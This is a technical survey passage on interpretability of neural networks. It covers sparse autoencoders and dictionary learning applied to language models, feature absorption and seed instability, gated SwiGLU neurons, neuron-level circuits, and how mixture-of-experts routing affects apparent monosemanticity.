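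### From image patches to BERT

Olshausen took part in one of the first applications to a transformer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in each layer. They learned one dictionary for all the layers by minimizing

½ ‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σ_i α_i, with every α_i ≥ 0,

where x is an activation vector, the columns of Φ are the patterns and α lists their activities. This is Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding. The procedure also kept the two loops of the 1996 model. For each batch of 200 vectors, the activities settled over as many as 1,000 steps, and then the dictionary changed slightly.

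Single entries of BERT's vectors had no clear meaning, but many of the dictionary's units did. One unit responded equally to all senses of the word "left" in the input layer, but by layer 4 it was much more active when "left" was a verb. Yun and colleagues fitted a classifier to this unit's activity alone. The classifier separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms, of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The comparison is narrow because it covers one hand-picked word, and the classifier had to handle only that word.

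Another unit responded to converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations in layer 6 were on such measurements, compared with 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. BERT therefore seems to build up the pattern over several layers, although these figures don't show what triggers the unit's weaker activations.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues replaced the settling process with a small network. Its encoder computes the features' activities, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

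f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here f lists the activities, W_e holds the encoder's weights, b_d and b_e are constant offsets, and d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The two terms have the same roles as in Olshausen and Field's cost function, and the penalty is the absolute value, one of the three they tried. The table compares their main experiment with the 2023 autoencoder.

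| | Model of V1, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 256 pixels | 512 neuron activations |
| Units in the dictionary | 192 | 4,096 in the main run, up to 131,072 |
| Sign of activity | positive or negative | zero or positive |
| How the activities arise | settling, with competition between units | one feedforward pass |
| What stops activity from shrinking | fixed variance for each unit | directions of length 1 |
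| Training examples | about 400,000 presentations | 8 billion |

The much larger dictionary reflects the superposition hypothesis, on which the 512 neurons hold many more than 512 features.

Bricken and colleagues used a single pass because it is fast enough for billions of examples and about as powerful as the model's own MLP blocks. They worried that an iterative method might be strong enough to recover information from the activations that the model itself could not use.

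Many later autoencoders replace the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest activities, as in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer.

### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block. Many of the MLP block's 512 neurons were polysemantic. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

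One of the researchers rated 412 slices of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the weakness of the earlier SoLU ratings, the rater saw examples from the whole range of a unit's activity, not just the top. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 indicated a fairly interpretable unit, and 0 meant the rater could not even guess what the unit stood for.

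In a second test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of when a unit was active and had to pick out the tokens that the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. Training never used the features' effects on the output, so this result is some evidence that the transformer uses the features.

The most detailed example was a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. No single neuron matched the feature. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different starting point, contained a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

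Even this feature was less selective when weakly active. When its activity was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active. The dictionary also lost some information. Running the transformer on the reconstructed activations kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

The experiment showed that a dictionary could find units that were easier to interpret than the neurons of this small model. But the main dictionary had eight units for every neuron, and the model had only 512 neurons to represent text in many languages, computer code and mathematics, which may be unusually few.

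### Larger dictionaries and better measurements

By 2024 researchers had applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 and GPT-4. The dictionary trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features. SAEBench, a standard set of tests, now covers measures including how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations, how well one feature picks out a given concept, and how precisely researchers can change a model's behaviour through its features.

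These measures can disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. Reconstruction was often nearly as good with far less than the full amount of data, but the features needed more to become consistent. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the full-data dictionary after training on 5 million vectors, and 29% did after 50 million.

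Bricken and colleagues had the impression that more data made features sharper. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data. Choosing unusually varied activations instead of random ones improved these scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse, so a dictionary can become easier to interpret while representing the model less accurately.

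### Dictionaries for untrained networks

An interpretable feature might reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and others randomized them too. A further control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so tokens had no consistent representation.

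For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features from examples, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. This is consistent with an earlier test in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and could interpret few features other than those for single tokens.

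A little algebra shows how a random network can have interpretable features. Suppose the vector for a token is already a sparse sum, x = Dz, where z lists a few active sources. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The result is a sum of the same sources with a new dictionary, WD, so an autoencoder could recover the sources after the network has scrambled their directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser than it was. As with Li and colleagues' networks trained on random pixels, we can learn little from sparseness alone.

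The features of trained and random networks differed in one respect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, not that autoencoders never do.

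*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this result among similar failures of other methods. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed a dead fish apparently responding to social scenes. The paper proposes testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, such as a random network. Sparse autoencoder features can also be checked by their effects on the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic script. A random network cannot pass such a test because it cannot predict text sensibly to begin with.

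### Different features from different seeds

If the activations had a single correct dictionary and training reliably found it, the starting weights would not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on an MLP block of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

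They paired the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted two features as shared if the encoder and the decoder both gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Two autoencoders with a larger dictionary, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

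Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single dictionary misses concepts that another would find. Autoencoders with the absolute-value penalty agreed more than those with TopK. Earlier studies that used this penalty with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

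Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. They compared only decoder directions, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 42%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

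Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features differed between runs but together covered much the same part of the activation space, so different runs seem to find different axes within a shared region. This can happen when no set of axes gives a lower training loss than another. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, a few features can divide the circle equally well from any starting angle. The overlap between runs is more useful for reconstructing activations than for listing concepts, because the individual features still depend on the seed.

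### The price of a single pass

The encoder has to do in one step what the 1996 model did by settling. Suppose three features have unit-length directions A, B and C in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. The result for A is 1 when A alone is active and −0.5 when B or C alone is active, which ReLU sets to 0. But when A and B are both active at 1, each lowers the other's result to 0.5, so the encoder outputs half the correct value for both. Settling without a penalty could recover 1 and 1.

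Changing A's weights does not solve this. The three directions add up to zero, so if the encoder gives the correct value for A when A is alone, its values for A when A appears with B and when A appears with C must add up to 1, although each should be 1.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved a general version. If there are more sources than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity recovers every sparse code, even when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. O'Neill and colleagues call this shortfall the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the same idea to define a sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding.

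O'Neill and colleagues compared learned activities with the true ones in a test with 16 artificial sources, three of them active, in eight dimensions. Full sparse coding achieved a correlation over 10% higher than an autoencoder did, and the dictionary it learned was about 10% closer to the true one.

The advantage of settling did not carry over to a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each.

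| How the activities arise | Reconstruction error | Average active features | Median score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feedforward pass | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Settling for 100 steps | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak result for settling to poor tuning. The encoder with a hidden layer did best on both error and interpretability, so features can be interpretable without a simple encoder. But the descriptions relied on each feature's ten strongest activations and don't address the worry that a powerful encoder could find information the model does not use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that the model's activations result from many rounds of computation, so a one-step encoder may be too weak.

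The theorem also considers every possible sparse code, whereas a real encoder needs to handle only the combinations that occur. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between features i and j as

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) × average of f_i f_j.

Overlapping directions don't affect this measure if the features are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams showed that when the encoder must use the decoder's directions without offsets or rescaling, training pushes the directions of features that are active together towards right angles. Ordinary autoencoders can compensate for overlap with offsets and separate encoder weights, so more of it remains. By reducing overlap, training can replace some of the competition that would require inhibitory connections in cortex.

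### Forcing features to be on or off

Like many other features, the Arabic feature was less selective when weakly active. An autoencoder could therefore use small differences in activity to store unrelated information. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tried to prevent this by allowing only the activities 0 and 1. Most of the paper's tests used a network closely related to the sparse autoencoder, but trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

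In SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, the average binary feature was at least as easy to describe as an ordinary one, but binary features gave worse reconstructions. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the ordinary features were slightly easier to describe.

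They suggest that information removed from weak activations moved into these busy features, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. The experiment doesn't establish all of this. One on-off unit cannot represent a source that varies in strength, so a binary dictionary needs other units to represent the strength. Some of the busy features may exist for that reason, even if the underlying sources are separable.

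### Feature absorption

A sparse code can also hide a concept that the model represents. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and the model's activation for a dog is the sum of the two. One dictionary has a feature for each direction. Another has the same animal feature, but its dog feature has the combined direction, (animal + dog)/√2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. The table gives each dictionary's total activity when a tenth of tokens concern dogs and another tenth concern other animals.

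| Token | Share | Separate directions | Combined direction for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10% | animal 1, dog 1 | animal 0, dog 1.41 |
| Other animal | 10% | animal 1 | animal 1 |
| Anything else | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Average total activity | | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the animal feature does not activate for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. TopK also favours the second dictionary, which needs only one active feature for a dog instead of two. Similarly, a feature for words that start with S might respond to "sun" and "seven" but not to "snake", if a feature for snakes already includes the S direction. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss such cases.

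In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proved that no feature in an optimal dictionary switches on only while another is active. In the first dictionary, the dog feature is active only when the animal feature is, so the dictionary cannot be optimal. Tilting the dog feature's direction towards "animal" by a small amount ε lets the animal feature be less active by ε for every dog, while the dog feature's activity rises only from 1 to √(1 + ε²), or by about ε²/2. For ε = 0.1, total activity for a dog falls from 2 to about 1.905. Further tilting keeps reducing it until the animal feature's activity reaches zero.

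Non-negativity limits the tilt when "dog" can occur without "animal", as with a toy dog. The tilted direction would add some "animal" to the toy's reconstruction, and the animal feature cannot take a negative value to cancel it. This resembles Dorrell and colleagues' condition for separate units in a neural code, where the range of combinations that occur also mattered more than correlation.

In a related effect, a feature can split into several when the dictionary gets larger. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features, and more at 16,384. Some of the new features were specific to digits or letters. Dorrell argues that sparse coding inevitably splits hierarchical concepts like this one, so the split is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

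Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption did not fall systematically with more training data. Some newer designs change the training objective instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, require small groups of features to rebuild the activations without the rest, which encourages those features to stay general. Absorption is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their MLP dictionaries, though they caution that the usual test suits the residual stream better.

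### The dictionary and the model's own neurons

Researchers design sparse autoencoders to meet most of the conditions behind the argument from cortex. Their units' activity is non-negative and penalized in training, they must preserve their input, and they can have as many units as the available compute allows. Their relatively interpretable features are therefore evidence that such conditions help, at least when the data have suitable structure. The neurons of an ordinary transformer did not learn under the same conditions.

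A dictionary's quality also cannot show whether the model's neurons are monosemantic. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cars. Their activations are (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a car, and a dictionary with those two directions describes them perfectly. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for a dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for a car, so both neurons now respond to both things. But rotating the dictionary's directions and the encoder's weights in the same way leaves every feature's activity, the reconstruction error and the penalty unchanged.

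The directions do differ between the two cases, since each feature uses a single neuron in the first and both neurons in the second. The Arabic feature, with its 27 sizeable weights, is closer to the second case. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. Either way, a successful dictionary shows that a model's activations have a sparse description, but it doesn't show that the model's neurons form a sparse code.

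## The neurons of current language models

A successful dictionary does not show whether the model's own neurons stand for single concepts, so researchers have to examine the neurons themselves. Several groups did this in 2026, and most concluded that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Most of these neurons are gated, so their activity can be negative, unlike that of neurons in cortex or the ReLU units in the proofs.

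### How a gated neuron works

A ReLU neuron compares the residual stream with one list of weights, whereas a gated neuron compares it with two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic for a common kind called SwiGLU. Normalization first turns the residual stream into a vector r. The neuron then computes a gate signal g = w_gate · r and an input signal u = w_in · r, and passes only the gate signal through a function called Swish:

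Swish(g) = g × sigmoid(g).

A large positive g comes out almost unchanged, and a large negative g comes out close to zero. The neuron's activation is the product

h = Swish(g) × u,

and the neuron adds h times its output weights v to the stream. The two signals can have four combinations of signs.

| Gate signal g | Input signal u | Swish(g) | Activation h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
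| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

The gate is open in the first two rows, and the sign of the input signal determines whether the neuron adds v to the stream or subtracts it. Unlike the synapses Lee and Seung considered, a gated neuron can therefore switch between exciting and inhibiting later neurons.

All 12 open models that Gerstner and Schütze studied have gated neurons. The Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close variant. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), the experts in mixture-of-experts models typically use SwiGLU too. Most current models therefore lack non-negative activity, which is one of the premises of the argument from cortex.

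In the last two rows of the table, the gate is nearly closed. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so these activations are weak, and researchers often treat Swish as a ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B whose behavior this approximation would miss. When "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron's gate signal is slightly negative and its input signal is positive, and the resulting negative activation makes "again" more likely. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that certain neurons separate very similar inputs by their syntax in the negative range of the signal that enters the activation function.

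Better performance does not seem to require non-negative activity either. Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, compared functions by how far their average output is from zero. Functions with mostly positive outputs, such as ReLU, made the loss fall faster at first, but bringing the average closer to zero gave a lower final loss. Larger vision and language models showed a similar pattern.

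Gating can also make a neuron more selective. In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the gate weights and the input weights were nearly at right angles, yet in several case studies both responded to the same concept. One neuron promotes "well" when both signals indicate that "well" is coming, as it might after "Oh". Weights at right angles can respond to the same concept because (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them. If both sets of weights were (1, 0), the neuron's activation would be strongly positive across half of the plane, but with one set at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1), it is strongly positive only in the quarter where both signals are positive.

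The earlier argument that a single feedforward pass cannot reproduce explaining away applies only to units that take one weighted sum, not to gated neurons. In that example, unit B had the pattern (0.8, 0.6) and had to stay silent for (1, 0) and (0, 1) at any brightness. A gated neuron can do this if its input signal is the first pixel and its gate signal is the second. Its activation is then zero for both single-pixel patterns and 0.31 for B's own pattern. Gating can therefore replace some of the competition in Olshausen and Field's model, although the neuron still does not respond to its neighbours' activity.

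### Two poles per neuron

Because strong activations can have either sign, researchers now often describe each neuron twice. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model writes one description of what makes a neuron's activation positive and another of what makes it negative. Cammarata's estimate likewise counts poles. Written out, a neuron's contribution to the stream is

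h v = h⁺ v + h⁻ (−v),

where h⁺ = max(h, 0) and h⁻ = max(−h, 0). The two poles are thus a pair of non-negative units with opposite output patterns.

This is the same operation as Hoyer's split into ON and OFF channels, but done after learning. Hoyer's units could learn separate weights for the two channels. The poles of a gated neuron could not develop as separate units, because they share one gate and one output vector, and any weight a later neuron gives the positive pole applies to the negative pole with the opposite sign. Any signed code can be split this way after training, so the split does not show that training favoured non-negative activity.

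Counting poles can make a mixed code look fairly clean. In the 45-degree mixture from the earlier example, one neuron carries (dog + car)/√2 and the other carries (dog − car)/√2.

| Picture | Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Active poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | none |
| Dog only | 0.71 | 0.71 | sum positive, difference positive |
| Car only | 0.71 | −0.71 | sum positive, difference negative |
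| Both | 1.41 | 0 | sum positive |

Neither neuron follows a single source. But the difference neuron's positive pole is active only for a dog and its negative pole only for a car, so two of the three poles that are ever active would look like single-concept units. Similarly, if 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

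Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose negative activations promote "when" and whose positive activations suppress it, much as a signed unit in the model of V1 represents an edge and its reverse. In their case study of an "again" neuron, however, the strongest negative activations had no obvious connection with that word.

Many of the neurons in these case studies were nearly one-sided, with a much larger peak on one side than on the other. It does not matter which side is positive, because reversing the signs of both w_in and v leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. For example, Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of the neuron that adds "John" in Llama 3.1 8B is open only when the neuron's activation is negative. Apart from its arbitrary sign, this neuron behaves like a non-negative unit. If most neurons are nearly one-sided, current models are closer to the non-negativity of cortex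 than their activation function suggests. The case studies do not show whether most neurons are, because Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too large to study. Arora and colleagues tested this on the verb task described earlier, in which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each unit by its contribution to the preference, kept the highest-scoring units and measured

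faithfulness = (preference with the kept units − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none).

A set of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score of 1, matching the features of sparse autoencoders whose dictionaries were eight times as wide as the vectors they described. With an older scoring method, the neurons had still needed somewhat larger circuits than the features did. Some of the apparent advantage of dictionaries therefore came from how researchers had searched for neurons, and some from comparing features with the MLP block's output instead of its neurons.

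In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of just one neuron in the capital group switched the answer from the capital to the state.

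Of the 23 neurons, 13 acted through negative activations. Neurons in these models therefore ordinarily contribute through negative as well as positive activity, and an audit of positive activations alone would have missed more than half of this circuit.

A small circuit is limited evidence about single concepts, because each of its neurons could have other roles in other tasks. The description of one neuron that helped to produce "Austin" mentions words ending in "un", which suggests a role beyond that city. The 23 neurons are also a selection, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

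### A second look at InceptionV1

The belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron came largely from studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as their main test case. Cammarata helped gather that evidence and now thinks the field, Cammarata included, misread it.

One piece of evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car in an unusual combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires both storage and recovery, as in the toy network, where an output layer recovers each feature from the shared units. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no published circuit that has both steps.

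The other evidence came from the network's last layer, where almost no neuron was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same but changing the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn. Afterwards, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons for specific kinds.

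This differs from the toy network, where unrelated features shared units because there were too few units. A likely reason is that the toy features have nothing in common, whereas two kinds of car look alike. In the earlier example with one on-off neuron and four equally common things, grouping any two of them gave the same loss. If two of the four were a car and a truck, one set of weights that detects wheels could pick out both, while a car and a dog would need weights for two separate appearances. The similarity of the inputs can therefore determine which concepts share a neuron even when every pairing gives the same loss.

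The retraining experiment is strong evidence that the layer was not unreadable simply because it had too few neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, and "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement in what the essay calls a working hypothesis. The neuron in Korznikov and colleagues' compressed block that combined body parts with time expressions is a counterexample from text, since those features seem no more closely related than cars and dogs.

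### Jobs, modes and outputs

Cammarata's audits of the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% does not show how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

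Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses that branch off from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step is easy to follow.

Tigges and colleagues tried to define a neuron's job more precisely. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare mode for tornadoes.

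They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model given only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that any such substitution could undo. The agents could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

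These tests show that short descriptions capture a neuron's strong activations well, but not that the neuron represents only one concept. A neuron that responded to dogs and cars would easily pass the first test if its description mentioned both. That test is also fairly easy because it uses random text, most of which has little to do with any given neuron. The simulation is harder to pass because it must reproduce activations token by token, but it too covers only the range where the neuron is highly active.

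Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

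By this measure a neuron can count as clean even if the inputs that activate it look unrelated, so the 1% cannot be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. This difference matters for the prediction from cortex because a receptive field describes what activates a neuron, and theories of sparse coding predict that each unit will follow one source in its input. A neuron that adds "John" for both a password program and a Gospel writer has a single effect but does not follow either subject.

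In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap nevertheless used output vectors to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword searches. One would expect these results if many neurons have a recognizable main purpose but few exactly match a category that people care about.

Cammarata and all of Tigges's coauthors work at Goodfire, which offers interpretability products for language models and the life sciences and therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that neurons are readable. Other evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford, and from Shone and Dunlap, who did their research through a fellowship at Anthropic. But the 90% estimate is based on Goodfire's preliminary audits, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

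All these results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn within a prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on such inputs if the neuron has a function that ordinary text rarely involves.

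### How many neurons a token needs

A sparse code should also use few units for each input. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, which kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and raised loss by 2.9%. They did not prune the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Counting this block as well, inneratom-ai found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

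It is hard to say whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models trained on children's stories, halving the width of the MLP blocks would raise the loss by about 2.7%. If roughly the same relation held for larger models, the weak activations would together lower the loss about as much as half of the neurons do.

inneratom-ai's study of 23 models included four families of dense models, which have no experts. In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

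| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed rises with model size because the 36-fold growth in total neurons far outweighs the fall in the share needed. Part of this rise may come from the test, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes the 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms.

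A larger model may draw on more concepts for each token, so these numbers do not show that the neurons are polysemantic. But a single word in context almost certainly does not involve 286,000 separate concepts. Many of the neurons must overlap in what they represent, draw very fine distinctions or make small corrections to one another's output. In Olshausen and Field's model, competition and the penalty on activity would remove much of this overlap. A layer can therefore be an inefficient code even if each of its neurons has one recognizable job.

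### What the router contributes

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router determines which tokens an expert's neurons process. Suppose a neuron would respond equally to dogs and cars, but the router sends its expert only text about animals. Measured on those tokens, it would look like a dog neuron. Using a generic clustering method, inneratom-ai found this kind of effect in two models. It may not occur in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

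Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models with neurons in dense models, across 12 models. For each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, they trained classifiers that could use only a limited number of neurons from one block. The best single expert neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, whereas dense models usually needed several neurons. A mixture-of-experts model with about one billion active parameters outperformed a dense model from the same family with seven times as many. The advantage of expert neurons was larger in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts.

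Part of this advantage probably comes from the method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, and they note that this routing already acts as a coarse filter. They also kept the best result for each concept across all layers and experts, which gives a model with many experts more chances to score well. Filtering can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of an expert's tokens contained the concept and the researchers did not rebalance them, a classifier that labelled every token positive would have an F1 score of 0.95.

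The router is part of the model, though, so a neuron that never receives text about cars cannot interfere with later layers by responding to cars. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows in a toy setting how this filtering can remove the need for features to share neurons. If few enough features are active at once, a mixture of experts with one feature per unit can reproduce any dense network of the simple kind the paper studies. In the earlier example with one hidden unit for a dog and a car, the router would send each to its own expert, and still only one unit would be active at a time.

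Routing cannot explain all of the 2026 results, because Qwen3-32B and the Llama models that Arora and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap studied are dense. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Herbst and colleagues measured between them. The two studies used different tests, and the gap may have more to do with single-neuron classifiers than with how many functions a neuron has.

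### Weak activations and the limits of a concept

The percentage of neurons classed as single-purpose depends on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on 200 tokens, all about the Titanic, and an activation of 1 on 9,800 tokens about assorted subjects. It would be classed as single-purpose only if the cutoff excluded the activations of 1.

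| What the auditor counts | Share that belongs to the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Only activations above half the peak | 100% |
| Every active token equally | 2% |
| Tokens in proportion to their activation | 17% |
| Tokens in proportion to their squared activation | 67% |

None of these choices is correct for every purpose. Cammarata argues that activations should keep their natural scale and that no single threshold suits every neuron. In Cammarata's experience, weaker activations mostly come from related material, as with the Titanic neuron. Tigges and colleagues give a better reason to concentrate on strong activations: neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. It is therefore reasonable to look there when describing what the model mainly does. The weak activations also matter when the claim is that a neuron follows one source, because an axis-aligned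 unit should be silent when its source is absent.

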